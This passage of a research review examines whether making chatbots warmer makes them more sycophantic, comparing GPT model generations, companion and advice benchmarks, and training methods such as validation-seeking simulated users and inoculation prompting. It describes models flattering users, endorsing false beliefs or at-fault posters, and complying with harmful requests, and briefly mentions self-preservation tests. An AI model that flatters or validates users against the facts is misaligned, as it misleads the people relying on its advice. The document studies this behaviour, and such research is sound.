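Control and steering experiments alter one model at a time in a laboratory, so they don't show whether the warmer chatbots people use are also more sycophantic. Researchers can investigate this question by comparing successive versions of one company's chatbot, or by giving the same test to chatbots from many companies. Comparing versions is more informative if the company changes only the tone between versions, and OpenAI came close to doing that in August 2025.

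### A friendlier GPT-5

OpenAI launched GPT-5 in August 2025, and some users found it too formal. On 15 August the company announced on X that it was making the model "warmer and friendlier", with small touches such as "Good question" and "Great start". It added that "Internal tests show no rise in sycophancy compared to the previous GPT-5 personality" (announcement reproduced in Dataconomy, *GPT-5 is now friendlier than before*, 2025).

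OpenAI's announcement, taken at face value, is a counterexample to the link because it reports that warmth rose and sycophancy did not. But it gives no figures for either and does not name the tests. OpenAI called the changes subtle, and if the link is real, a small increase in warmth should produce only a small increase in sycophancy, which a test could easily miss. For example, if the old version gave sycophantic answers to 10% of 500 test prompts, the new version's rate would have to be almost 4 percentage points higher for the difference to be statistically significant. The average sycophancy-specific gap in the Oxford experiment, which made models much warmer, was 3.4 points.

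The result also depends on whether the tests count praise. Futurism's *Leave 4o Alone* noted that OpenAI had not explained how praising what users write differs from sycophancy. The difference is whether the praise is deserved. "Good question" is courteous when the question is good, but a model that says it every time also praises bad questions. In *Mob Rule and Sycophancy*, a thread on OpenAI's forum, a user complained that "Great question!" had started to appear in answers. One complaint is weak evidence, but researchers could easily test for this by comparing how often a model praises strong questions and how often it praises weak ones.

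### From GPT-4o to GPT-5

The move from GPT-4o to GPT-5 was a larger change in the opposite direction. Users found GPT-5 more formal, and an independent audit found it less sycophantic. The audit, *LLM Spirals of Delusion* by Kirgis, Hawriluk and colleagues, had another model play a user who was drifting into conspiracy theories, mania or pseudoscience. Each conversation began with one of 14 prompts and ran for 20 turns. Two research assistants marked every reply for sycophancy, pushback and six other behaviours. In ChatGPT itself, GPT-4o showed about three times as much harmful behaviour per turn as GPT-5, after weighting for severity. GPT-5 pushed back more, but it still averaged nearly one instance of sycophancy per reply.

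Warmth and sycophancy therefore both seem to have fallen, as we would expect if they are linked. But a new model differs from its predecessor in far more than tone, and OpenAI had a strong reason to train against sycophancy after withdrawing the GPT-4o update that April. The rubric also defines sycophancy as "Overt praise or sycophancy towards the user", so a less effusive model would score as less sycophantic even if it agreed with false claims just as often.

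Users may also have felt a loss of warmth for reasons unrelated to tone. When OpenAI announced in January 2026 that it would retire GPT-4o, thousands of people protested, saying that it was warm and understanding and that newer models were cold. *Clinical Assessment of Psychological Safety Across GPT Model Generations* attributes this "lost empathy" to a change in how the models handle crises. GPT-4o was cautious but missed crises, while its successors are more alert and sometimes say too much. If so, some of the coldness people felt came from models raising concerns they had not asked about. How warm a model seems would then depend partly on what it says, and softer wording might not restore the lost warmth.

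The audit also gives reasons to distrust comparisons between named versions. GPT-4o showed almost twice as much harmful behaviour through the API, the interface that programmers use, as it did in ChatGPT. For GPT-5 the gap was smaller, and ChatGPT showed more harmful behaviour than the API. Kirgis and colleagues compared their API tests of GPT-5 from October 2025 with results from the same prompts in August. In August harmful behaviour outweighed good behaviour by about ten to one, and in October the ratio was roughly reversed. The results of a single GPT-5 test may therefore apply only to the interface and month in which it was run.

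### Validation and challenge in 28 models

*CompanionBench* (Liu, Chai and colleagues, 2026) tested 28 models as emotional companions. Each model held 20-turn conversations with 500 simulated users, and judge models scored it from 1 to 10 on ten abilities. The researchers deliberately left out warmth, which they regard as a matter of style. The ability closest to warmth is emotional validation, which means responding to the particulars of what someone feels. The ability closest to resisting sycophancy is calibrated challenge. It applies when users condemn themselves in sweeping terms, such as "I'm destined to be alone forever", and either the judge considers this distorted or the user wants the model to agree.

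These are the scores for half of the models in the English conversations:

| Model | Emotional validation | Calibrated challenge |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 6.18 | 5.17 |
| GPT-4.1 | 8.25 | 7.16 |
| GPT-5.1 | 8.57 | 7.70 |
| GPT-5.5 | 8.74 | 7.93 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 8.21 | 7.45 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 8.56 | 7.82 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 8.71 | 7.94 |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 8.06 | 7.16 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 8.66 | 7.96 |
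| Gemma 4 31B | 8.37 | 7.16 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 7.05 | 5.71 |
| MiniMax M2-her | 7.17 | 6.74 |
| Doubao character model, older | 4.15 | 3.59 |
| Doubao character model, newer | 7.71 | 6.12 |

Across all 28 models, the two scores have a correlation of 0.97, calculated from the published averages. Without the five models that score lowest on validation, it is still about 0.83. Both scores rose with each successive OpenAI model in the table. If validating people's feelings made a model reluctant to challenge them, we would expect one score to fall as the other rose.

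However, the scoring makes this result almost inevitable, because a blunt but honest model can't do well. A reply earns full marks for challenge only if it acknowledges the feeling before offering another view, and a cold correction scores near the bottom, close to outright agreement. Scores on the ten abilities also mostly reflect general quality, since each has a correlation of at least 0.93 with the other nine combined. The scores for calibrated challenge come from only 32 to 147 conversations per model, and DeepSeek V4 Pro, which judged the replies for the table, gave its own the highest challenge score.

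Another problem is that GPT-4o has the second-lowest score for emotional validation in the table, even though its users valued it for its warmth. The rubric evidently does not measure warmth as users perceive it, though it may be a better guide than users to whether a reply helps someone.

The same scoring rule makes the results more useful as evidence that warm correction is possible. Replies much like the warm correction given to the user with the cold get high marks for challenge, and several models average nearly 8 out of 10. If we trust the judge, this is evidence against an unbreakable link between warmth and sycophancy, at least in this kind of conversation.

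Liu and colleagues mainly conclude that models substitute warmth for substance, by which they mean attentive support, such as staying with a person's uncertainty without rushing to solve it. In the English conversations, the judge recorded 27,476 failures, including 3,709 of empty encouragement and 1,748 of forcing a positive mood on the user. Only 223 were cases of sycophantic validation, or fewer than two per hundred conversations. A model that replies "you've got this" to someone in distress fails their test without agreeing with anything false. The finding is therefore mostly about shallow kindness and provides little evidence on whether warm models endorse mistakes.

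One result fits the idea that people find disagreement less welcoming. After adjustment for their other abilities, chatbots that were better at challenging users drew out less personal disclosure from simulated users (a partial correlation of −0.54 in one language and −0.30 in the other). But Liu and colleagues had designed the model that played these users to reveal more when a reply made them feel heard, and to withdraw when it judged or rushed them.

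### Comfort when it helps and when it doesn't

A better test would measure whether a model can comfort people who want comfort and still tell them when a plan won't work. In *When Empathy Misses the Goal*, Ariel and Laban (2026) come close to this by giving 18 models 230 invented requests for advice. In some requests, a fixed fact such as an eligibility deadline rules out what the user wants to do, and in half of these the user is also distressed. In others, the user only wants comfort.

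The researchers scored replies with a deletion test. They mentally removed every purely supportive sentence and asked whether what remained was still a useful answer. If the remainder was thin, comfort had taken the place of help. For users who only wanted comfort they reversed the scale, so that unrequested problem-solving counted as the failure. The table gives failure rates for some of the models:

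| Model | Plan can't work, user calm | Plan can't work, user distressed | User only wants comfort |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| GPT-4o | 30.8% | 3.1% | 15.2% |
| GPT-5.4 | 0.0% | 0.0% | 5.7% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 52.3% | 12.3% | 5.7% |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 0.0% | 4.6% | 0.0% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 0.0% | 0.0% | 22.9% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 0.0% | 1.5% | 0.0% |
| Mistral 7B | 6.2% | 20.0% | 41.9% |
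| Llama 3 8B | 21.5% | 53.8% | 34.3% |

Across all 18 models, those that did badly with plans that can't work also tended to do badly at comforting users. The rank correlation between the combined failure rate for such plans (the first two columns) and the failure rate for comfort (the last column) is about 0.5. If the ability to comfort brought a tendency to placate, the correlation would be negative. From GPT-4o to GPT-5.4, and between their smaller versions, OpenAI's models improved both at telling users that a plan would fail and at simply comforting them.

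A single model that was warm without being sycophantic would refute an unbreakable link, and Gemini 2.5 Pro comes closest here. It did not fail on any of the 130 impossible plans or the 35 requests for comfort, although the second sample is so small that its true failure rate there could be as high as 8%. But Ariel and Laban did not measure how warm the replies seemed, and their main test counted replies in which comfort replaced help, which is not the same as sycophancy. A model can flatter a hopeless plan and still list the obstacles. In a separate check, two people scored 80 replies for both faults and found sycophancy in 28, displaced help in 6, and both in only 3. A model with a perfect score on the main test could therefore still be sycophantic. The replies to calm users with impossible plans are the best guide, because a good answer has to disappoint those users.

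Ariel and Laban also give some evidence about the preference view. Models that the public ranked higher in Chatbot Arena were less likely to offer comfort instead of help (a rank correlation of −0.71 across 15 models). This suggests that voters don't favour models that placate, though the higher-ranked models are also more capable in general. GPT-4o is an exception, as it ranked near the top but often reassured people whose plans couldn't work.

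The most useful comparison for testing whether the link comes from human text is between three versions of OLMo-2 7B that share the same pretraining. The base model offered comfort instead of help to 52.3% of distressed users with impossible plans. The rate was still 52.3% after fine-tuning on examples, but fell to 13.8% after preference training. Later training was therefore enough to change this behaviour a great deal. If people reward soothing replies, the view that the link comes from preference training would predict a rise instead. However, two judge models scored the replies, and the base model's failures may reflect a general inability to give advice.

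### Tests that score only one of the two

Most published comparisons measure sycophancy but not warmth. When Anthropic and OpenAI tested each other's public models, *Findings from a Pilot Anthropic–OpenAI Alignment Evaluation Exercise* (Bowman, Srivastava and colleagues, 2025) reported on sycophancy, whistleblowing, self-preservation and help with misuse, none of which concerns tone. Spiral-Bench, the test that Kirgis and colleagues adapted, scores nine behaviours, none of them warmth. The Decoder's *Spiral-Bench shows which AI models most strongly reinforce users' delusional thinking* reports safety scores from 22.4 for a version of DeepSeek-R1 to over 86 for GPT-5 and OpenAI's o3. It also uses the label "the cold shower" for the open model gpt-oss-120B. The label suggests firmer models may sound colder, but nobody rated their tone.

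Anthropic has published its own figures on sycophancy in conversations where people ask its Claude models for personal guidance. According to the company's description, quoted in Willison (2026), an automatic classifier checked whether Claude would push back, hold its position, keep praise in proportion and speak frankly. It found sycophancy in 9% of these conversations overall, but in 25% of those about relationships and 38% of those about spirituality. The classifier did not score warmth. The differences between topics matter when comparing companies, because a chatbot that people mostly consult about relationships will appear more sycophantic than one they consult about careers, even if the two behave identically.

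The third version of EQ-Bench puts chatbots through difficult role-played conversations and has a judge model score each one separately for warmth (a "Friendly, kind, and approachable tone"), assertiveness (which includes pushing back when needed), and compliance. If the link between warmth and sycophancy holds across companies, warmer chatbots should be less assertive and more compliant. But compliance covers both following instructions and agreeing with the user, so a positive correlation with warmth could come from instruction-following alone. The same judge also gives every score, and may rate a gentle reply as less assertive just because it is gentle.

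### What a correlation between chatbots can establish

Even perfect scores for warmth and sycophancy would leave the cause of a correlation unclear. Suppose that two companies each make a chatbot and then a warmer version of it, with these invented results:

| Chatbot | Warmth (out of 10) | Sycophantic replies |
|---|---|---|
| Company A, original | 5 | 40% |
| Company A, warmer | 7 | 45% |
| Company B, original | 8 | 10% |
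| Company B, warmer | 9 | 15% |

Making the chatbot warmer raised sycophancy by 5 points at both companies. But the correlation between warmth and sycophancy across the four chatbots is about −0.75, because company B trained harder against sycophancy and also happened to make friendlier products. Someone who saw only this correlation would conclude that warmth protects against sycophancy. CompanionBench and the advice test could both hide a real link in this way, since the developers with the most resources probably improve every quality they measure.

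A positive correlation would be just as hard to interpret, because companies share training methods as well as human text. Adding models helps less than it seems, because the 28 models in CompanionBench come from only ten companies. To separate the explanations, researchers need model families like OLMo-2, whose versions share their pretraining and differ in a known way afterwards.

Differences in model size can also distort comparisons. In the advice test, models with 8 billion parameters or fewer offered comfort instead of help to 33% of distressed users with impossible plans, compared with 15% for open models with at least 32 billion. When users only wanted comfort, the failure rate differed less, at 32% for the small models and 26% for the large ones. A study that mixed small and large models could therefore find a relation between the two abilities that is only due to size.

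Judge models add another source of error because they may mistake kind wording for agreement. Ariel and Laban had outside raters score a sample of replies for how far comfort had replaced help. The raters' agreement with each other was 0.79, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement, but their agreement with two judge models was only 0.49. Liu and colleagues found that the judge GPT-5.1 favoured models from its own maker by 0.2 to 0.3 points out of 10, while their two leading English models were only 0.03 points apart.

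Finally, a test can't distinguish between models that get the same score. Five of the 18 models never comforted a user with an impossible plan instead of helping, so the test can't show whether the warmest of the five came closest to doing so. Tests that nearly every model fails, such as the multiple-choice opinion questions that Shi and colleagues used, have the same limitation.

The claim that the link is unbreakable is the easiest to test by comparing chatbots, because one good counterexample would refute it. The counterexample would be a chatbot that seems warm to ordinary people, rarely adopts a user's mistake on a test where it could do worse, and performs at least as well as its rivals at other things. The scores for GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.8 and Gemini 2.5 Pro make it likely that such chatbots exist, but none of the three has taken all of these tests. In only a few days, people could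 rate the warmth of their replies to the false-belief questions from the Oxford experiment, with any corrections hidden from the raters.

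## Whether training can produce a warm model that still corrects people

Some finished chatbots are probably both warm and frank, but comparing them doesn't show what a developer gives up to make them that way. Training experiments can show this, and they are also the most direct test of the strongest claim about the link, that nobody can remove it without loss.

### The trade-off frontier

Suppose a developer could train one model in every possible way and score each version for warmth and accuracy, where accuracy includes correcting users' mistakes. The trade-off frontier, A(w), is the highest accuracy among versions with a warmth of at least w. It cannot rise as w increases, because a higher minimum warmth only rules versions out. Training cannot break the link between warmth and sycophancy if A(w) falls across the range of warmth that users care about.

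A model that loses accuracy as it gets warmer may be moving along the frontier, the highest accuracy possible at each level of warmth, so no other training would have done better. But it may also have dropped below the frontier because it was trained badly, and a better method could then produce the same warmth with a smaller loss of accuracy. Researchers can't try every kind of training, so they know only the best results so far. A new method shifts this known frontier if it makes a model more accurate than earlier versions that were equally warm. If it fails to do so, other methods might still succeed.

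As a small example, Shi and colleagues tried eight system prompts on Llama 3.1 8B, five of which are in the table. A judge model scored the empathy of Llama's answers to counselling questions. MASK gives the model requests such as writing a persuasive article claiming that the moon landing was a hoax, and tests whether it contradicts the beliefs it otherwise states. The last column is the share of opinion questions on which the model did not simply match the user's view.

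| Prompt | Empathy (1–5) | TruthfulQA | MASK honesty | Did not match the user |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Minimal, no emotional language | 3.47 | 74.3% | 50.4% | 3.7% |
| Light warmth | 3.75 | 74.4% | 44.0% | 5.4% |
| Accuracy first, warmth second | 3.78 | 79.9% | 84.8% | 22.8% |
| Oxford warmth instructions | 4.67 | 57.9% | 38.4% | 5.0% |
| Extreme warmth | 4.69 | 67.7% | 48.0% | 6.9% |

The accuracy-first prompt beat the minimal prompt on every measure, so the minimal prompt was below the frontier. The Oxford instructions were also below it, at least on these measures, because the extreme prompt was slightly warmer and did better on the other three. None of the eight prompts combined an empathy score above 4 with the accuracy-first results, but none asked for both extreme warmth and strict accuracy. The drop in TruthfulQA scores at high warmth could therefore be a real limit, or it could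 be because the researchers didn't test such a prompt.

The relationship between warmth and accuracy may also differ between models. In the Oxford team's experiments, training Llama-70B to be colder made it more accurate, as one would expect if warmth traded off against accuracy, but the same training barely changed Qwen-32B's accuracy.

*From Generation to Collaboration* (2026) reports an apparent trade-off between empathy and factual accuracy in medical replies. Gemini 2.5 Flash edited replies to make them "Empathic", "High Empathic" or "Extreme Empathic". Modest editing kept more than 90% of the factual content intact, but extreme editing nearly doubled the length and lowered factual precision by 13 points. Recall stayed stable, so the edited replies kept the original facts but added claims that the original didn't support. Limiting the length might avoid much of this loss, in which case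 the trade-off would reflect wordiness more than warmth.

### Matching the training data to the tests

Shi and colleagues blamed much of the Oxford result on distribution shift, since ordinary ShareGPT replies also damaged their models. They therefore built a training set of 4,803 examples from ten sources that resemble their tests. GPT-4o wrote two sets of replies to the same prompts. One set followed the Oxford warmth instructions throughout. The other, which they call adaptive, used a tone that depended on the source:

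| Tone | Share of examples | Sources |
|---|---|---|
| Direct | 39.6% | Mathematics, logic, law |
| Professional | 29.1% | Medicine, safety |
| Warm | 16.7% | Mental health conversations |
| Firm | 14.6% | Examples meant to reduce sycophancy |

The adaptive set teaches a model when to be warm, but it doesn't teach warm correction, because the 703 examples meant to reduce sycophancy have a firm tone. The uniformly warm set is closer to a test of warm correction, but GPT-4o wrote its replies under instructions that had made other models more sycophantic, and it may have given in to the user in some of them.

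The results were as follows, with the sycophancy rates converted to numbers of questions:

| Model | Version | Did not match the user (of 900) | MASK honesty | Empathy (1–5) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | Original | 33 | 50% | 3.47 |
| | Warm | 33 | 27% | 3.61 |
| | Adaptive | 86 | 42% | 3.57 |
| Qwen3 8B | Original | 58 | 31% | 3.95 |
| | Warm | 58 | 22% | 3.56 |
| | Adaptive | 71 | 51% | 3.69 |
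| DeepSeek-R1 8B | Original | 39 | 68% | 3.55 |
| | Warm | 50 | 55% | 3.64 |
| | Adaptive | 50 | 62% | 3.58 |

Uniform warmth left sycophancy the same in two models and slightly lower in the third. This seems to be only weak evidence against the link, because the original models had almost no room to get worse on this test, as in the ShareGPT experiment. Only the adaptive Llama clearly improved, and it still matched the user about 90% of the time.

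Uniform warmth also lowered MASK honesty in all three models, by 23, 9 and 13 points. The test has only 125 questions, so the fall for Qwen3 could be chance, but the fall for Llama is too large to be. The warm models also all did worse than the adaptive ones, although both were trained on the same prompts. This is evidence that warmth has a downside, but not necessarily that warm models agree with users more. A model that writes a requested article about a faked moon landing may be following the request rather than accepting the claim, and it hasn't told the user that the landing was fake.

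The results for warmth look much better on tests of factual knowledge. On TriviaQA, TruthfulQA and MedQA together, uniform warmth did not lower Llama's score, and it lowered DeepSeek-R1's by 0.7 points and Qwen3's by 1 point, compared with drops of 5 to 6 points after warm training on ShareGPT. The adaptive models did no better than the warm ones. The warm Llama was also not much more sensitive to emotion than the original. Adding an emotional remark to the questions lowered its TriviaQA score by 5 points and the original's by 4.

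This result is less impressive for two reasons. The new set is less than a third as large as the ShareGPT one, so the models had about 150 updates instead of 500, and less training does less damage whatever its content. Some of the examples also come from the training portions of the test benchmarks, including MedQA, and practice on similar questions could have hidden a loss from warmth. A no-tone control on the same 4,803 prompts would show whether it did, but Shi and colleagues trained one only on ShareGPT.

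It is also unclear how much warmer the models became. Shi and colleagues built their own empathy evaluators, which scored the uniformly warm version highest in 17 of 18 comparisons. People helped validate these evaluators but didn't rate the trained models. When two replies were similar in length and content and differed only in empathy, the evaluators agreed with people's ordering only 55–61% of the time, counting near-ties as disagreements.

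### Rewarding empathy directly

Shi and colleagues also ran one experiment with reinforcement learning. They trained Qwen2.5 7B on 3,000 prompts from emotional conversations. A judge model scored each reply for how well it understood the user, how warmly it expressed that understanding and whether it met an unspoken need. The reward included a smaller term for general quality, in which the judge rated accuracy without a reference answer to check against.

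The empathy score on the counselling test rose from 3.59 to 3.92. Accuracy on TriviaQA fell from 35% to 29%, and MASK honesty fell from 26% to 20%. The model didn't match the user on about 28 of 900 opinion questions, compared with about 32 before, which is no real change. Mathematics and TruthfulQA scores stayed the same. This looks like movement along the frontier, but the evidence is thin. The fall in MASK honesty was seven or eight questions, and the researchers call this single run preliminary.

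Zhang, Xie and colleagues (2026), in *Lowering the Bar for Everyone*, ran a much better controlled experiment. They started from RLVER, a method in which a language model plays users with different personalities and goals, and the reward is the simulated user's emotional state at the end of the conversation. In RLVER's standard set of users, 24.6% privately want to hear that they did nothing wrong. They trained Qwen2.5 7B with 0%, 12%, 24.6% or 50% of such users and kept everything else the same.

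They tested the models on 1,000 Reddit posts about personal conflicts, half by people the forum had judged to be at fault. A reply counted as an endorsement if it told the poster they were not in the wrong and named no fault of theirs. This definition separates tone from content quite well. Of 52 warm replies that also named a fault, the judge models labelled only 7 as endorsements.

The original model endorsed 34% of the at-fault posters. After training without validation-seeking users, the figure was 34–36%. Each 10-percentage-point increase in the share of such users raised it by about 3 points as scored by one judge model and 4 as scored by another. The effect remained when a general rating of the conversation replaced the emotional reward, so it doesn't depend on explicitly rewarding the model for making users happy.

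Signal detection theory, a way of analysing yes-or-no judgements, shows what the model had learned. It uses two quantities:

d′ = z(H) − z(F)

c = −½ [z(H) + z(F)]

Here H is the rate at which the model endorses posters who are not at fault, F is the rate at which it endorses posters who are at fault, and z converts a rate to a position on the normal curve. A high d′ means the model distinguishes the two groups well, and a low c means it endorses people readily. For the original model, H was 61% and F was 34%, so d′ was about 0.69. If F rises to 45% and d′ stays the same, H rises to 71%.

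Raising the share of validation-seeking users in training from 0% to 50% lowered c by 0.46, while d′ rose slightly. The model could still tell who was at fault but needed less reason to take someone's side. Asking for honesty hardly helped, as endorsement rose by 11 points for at-fault posters who asked to be told if they were wrong, compared with 13 for those who asked for nothing. When the model could see each simulated user's goal during training, it learned to endorse those who wanted validation, whether or not they were at fault, and mostly became stricter with the rest.

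This is strong evidence that the make-up of the feedback determines how much sycophancy comes with this kind of training. But it also partly supports the preference view, because the sycophancy comes from what some users want. A company that learns from real users can't simply set the share of those users to zero.

The experiment doesn't establish that a model can become warmer without becoming more sycophantic. The trained models scored between 48 and 58 on EQ-Bench 3, against 50.3 for the original, and their scores didn't depend on the share of validation-seeking users in training. A separate measure of emotional validation didn't rise either. The model trained without validation-seeking users may therefore have avoided sycophancy without gaining any warmth. The results do show that sycophancy can increase without a measured increase in warmth, since endorsement rose by 6 to 25 points.

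Some empathetic models released by other researchers may have the same problem. Five of the six that Zhang and colleagues could use were more likely than their original versions to endorse at-fault posters who asked for honesty. For one of them, Kardia-R1, the rate rose from 30% to 64%. These models also differ from their originals in data, reward and algorithm, so the mix of users may not be the cause.

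### Blunt users and calm replies

In most friendly conversations the user is friendly too, so those conversations contain few examples of someone staying kind while resisting pressure. Cheung and Yang (2026) tried to supply such examples in *Low-Agreeableness Persona Conditioning for Safe LLM Fine-Tuning*. They had GPT-4o rewrite the user's messages in ShareGPT conversations to be sceptical, blunt and resistant to social pressure, then write warm, calming replies. They compared this with the Oxford method, which rewrites only the assistant's replies.

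They chose blunt users after a pilot that trained Llama 3.1 8B on ten sets of conversations, each with users who were high or low on one of the Big Five personality traits. Training on conversations with users low in agreeableness produced the safest model. The main experiments reuse both Llama 3.1 8B and the pilot's safety test, so results on the other three models are a fairer test of the method.

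The outcome was how often a model complied with 300 harmful requests. Warmth is the Oxford team's automatic score, adjusted here for length.

| Model | Complied: original | Complied: Oxford method | Complied: blunt users, calm replies | Warmth gain: Oxford method | Warmth gain: blunt users, calm replies |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 95.7% | 56.3% | 27.7% | +0.030 | +0.017 |
| Mistral 7B | 60.7% | 36.0% | 26.7% | +0.028 | +0.013 |
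| Qwen2.5 7B | 40.3% | 49.0% | 41.3% | +0.012 | +0.022 |
| SmolLM3 3B | 38.0% | 51.7% | 42.3% | +0.008 | +0.009 |

The new method made every model warmer than its original and less compliant than its Oxford-style counterpart. But the difference in compliance is statistically significant only for Llama after Cheung and Yang's correction for multiple comparisons, and the new method added little more than half as much warmth to Llama as Oxford-style training did. The Llama and Mistral results could therefore be movement along the frontier. Qwen2.5 and SmolLM3 were at least as warm as their Oxford-style counterparts and somewhat safer, which would fit a shift of the frontier, but those differences could be chance.

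On a second safety test, the new method did better than the Oxford method for three models and worse for Qwen2.5 (38% harmful responses compared with 32%). In a separate experiment with mental health conversations, it did better on both tests for all four models. General knowledge scores fell by 1.5 to 3.9 points.

The scoring may make the calming replies look better than they are. A response counted as compliance if it contained none of about 30 refusal phrases, such as "I'm sorry". In one published reply to a request for methods of torture, the model apologises and says it isn't sure what the user means. That counts as a refusal, although the model hasn't objected to anything.

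The design also leaves the cause unclear. Cheung and Yang instructed GPT-4o to refuse harmful requests when needed and to avoid sycophantic agreement when writing the calming replies, but the Oxford instructions include neither requirement. To test whether the blunt users matter, the researchers would need to train on the same calming replies to ordinary users. They did train on blunt users with the original replies. For three of the four models, the version trained this way complied least often, but warmth either hardly changed or fell.

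Cheung and Yang conclude that warmth and compliance go together because of the training data, not empathy itself, but their evidence from inside the models only weakly supports this. In Llama, the cosine similarity between the directions for warmth and compliance was 0.85 before training. The Oxford method reduced it to 0.03, and the new method reduced it by almost exactly the same amount. The difference in similarity between the two trained versions is too small to explain why one complied twice as often as the other.

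They also did not measure sycophancy. Refusing to explain how to hurt someone is different from telling a pleasant person they have their facts wrong, and a model could learn one without the other. The same approach could address sycophancy if the blunt users insisted on false beliefs and the replies kindly corrected them.

### Explaining agreement away

Another method, inoculation prompting, trains the model on data that contain the unwanted habit, with an added instruction that asks for it. The developer removes the instruction before people use the model. The insecure-code experiment described earlier, in which the user asked for the bad code, used the same idea.

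*Inoculation Prompting* (2025) tries to reduce sycophancy by instructing a model to misbehave during training. Gemma 2B learned to confirm whatever the user proposed by training on arithmetic problems in which the user's solution was always correct. With most of the wordings tested, telling the model during this training that the user was right made it less likely to confirm wrong solutions afterward, including on other kinds of task.

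Instructions to praise the user reduced praise, but they mostly didn't reduce false agreement, and some increased it. This suggests that praise and agreement are separate habits in this model, as the steering experiments found for other models. A developer who trains on warm replies should therefore add an instruction to assume that the user is right, because an instruction to be warm would suppress the warmth as well. None of these studies tested this with warmth training.

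This method may not work cleanly. Another paper with the same main title, *Inoculation Prompting: Eliciting traits from LLMs during training can suppress them at test-time* (2025), suggests that the instruction works by reducing the pressure on a model to change. If an instruction already makes the model agree with users, the model has less to learn about agreeing. But suppressing one trait can disturb another. In one experiment, an instruction meant to stop a model from learning to write in Spanish also affected how much it learned to write in capital letters. The paper covers only fine-tuning on examples, so the method may not carry over to reinforcement learning. The method may also do little if the warm replies contain no agreement and the model infers an agreeable character from their tone alone.

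### Rewarding warmth and correction together

The most obvious approach is to give a model separate rewards for warmth and for correctness. The difficulty is deciding what the second reward should measure. *AI Empathy Erodes Cognitive Autonomy in Younger Users* (2026) proposes subtracting a "Sycophancy Penalty" from the usual reward for helpfulness:

reward = helpfulness − 0.1 × max(0, similarity − 0.3)

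Similarity is how closely the emotional tone of the reply matches that of the user's message, so the penalty ignores the reply's content. If the warm correction for the user with the cold has a similarity of 0.8 and the cold-toned endorsement of antibiotics has 0.2, the correction loses 0.05 and the endorsement loses nothing. A model trained this way could become colder without becoming more honest. The settings are theoretical, and the proposal includes no training results.

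Many tests of social sycophancy could mislead a developer in the same way. In *Receptiveness, Not Sycophancy*, Isley, Gaebler and colleagues (2026) had a language model rewrite Reddit comments that told posters they were in the wrong. They asked it to keep the verdict but increase conversational receptiveness, which means using language that shows a willingness to consider a view one disagrees with. The rewrites kept the verdict in 98% of cases but scored much higher on four common measures of social sycophancy. Training a model to lower those scores would discourage it from disagreeing kindly.

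In an experiment with 200 participants, rewriting human comments to be more receptive raised their perceived quality by 1.5 points on a seven-point scale. Participants also thought the posters would be more likely to listen, and said they would rather take their own problems to the author of the receptive version. The pattern was the same among participants who thought the poster was in the wrong. For comments written by chatbots, the gain in perceived quality was only 0.13 points, perhaps because chatbots already write fairly receptively. The experiment provides some of the best evidence that people value warm correction when they see it, although the participants were judging advice to somebody else.

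Isley and colleagues also found that telling a model to be receptive can make it more deferential. When the model first formed its own judgement and then wrote a receptive reply based on that judgement, it became substantially more receptive without becoming more deferential. This is a prompting method, not a training method, but a developer could use it to write thousands of warm corrections for fine-tuning.

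Prompts that stress only accuracy seem less successful in long conversations. *FIGS* (Pulipaka, Binkyte and colleagues, 2026) had a simulated user press eight models over ten turns, and scored sycophancy separately from whether the model acknowledged the user's feelings appropriately. The models either gave in or, when told to prioritise accuracy, became cold. This is the strongest sign of a real trade-off among the recent tests. But the benchmark favours hard cases, because the researchers built two versions of each scenario and, when only one made a particular DeepSeek model fail, kept that one. An instruction that mentions only accuracy also gives a model no reason to stay warm.

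Pulipaka and colleagues write that no training method has yet been established as a fix. They cite studies in which carefully filtered data still produced sycophancy, whether models were fine-tuned on examples or trained on preferences.

### How close any result comes

None of these experiments trained a model to be less sycophantic and found that people rated it as warm as before. The adaptive Llama came closest. It matched users' opinions less often and scored 0.1 points higher for empathy on a five-point scale, but the empathy score came from a judge model, and the Llama still went along with the user nine times out of ten. Isley and colleagues asked people about the quality of rewritten comments, not about warmth. Ibrahim and colleagues had people rate the warmth of trained models, but didn't try to make those models less sycophantic.

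The evidence leans against the strongest claim about the link but does not refute it. Simple prompts improved both empathy and honesty, and warmth training on suitable data barely reduced factual accuracy. The failures mostly come from methods that did not encourage the model to correct people. The most important exception is the fall in MASK honesty, because it occurred in all three models even though their training data included examples meant to reduce sycophancy.

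Shi and colleagues suggest rewarding empathy and checked correctness together in reinforcement learning. To trace the frontier, researchers could train several copies of a model with

reward = warmth + λ × correctness

and give each copy a different λ. The correctness reward should use questions in which the user states a false belief, and the original model should get perhaps half of them right, so that its score can move in either direction. People should rate the warmth of the finished models, since a judge model that supplies the reward can learn nothing about its own mistakes. If sycophancy falls as λ rises and warmth stays level over a wide range, the two are compatible in practice. If every gain in correctness costs warmth, even with many examples of kind disagreement in the training data, that would be the first good evidence of a limit.
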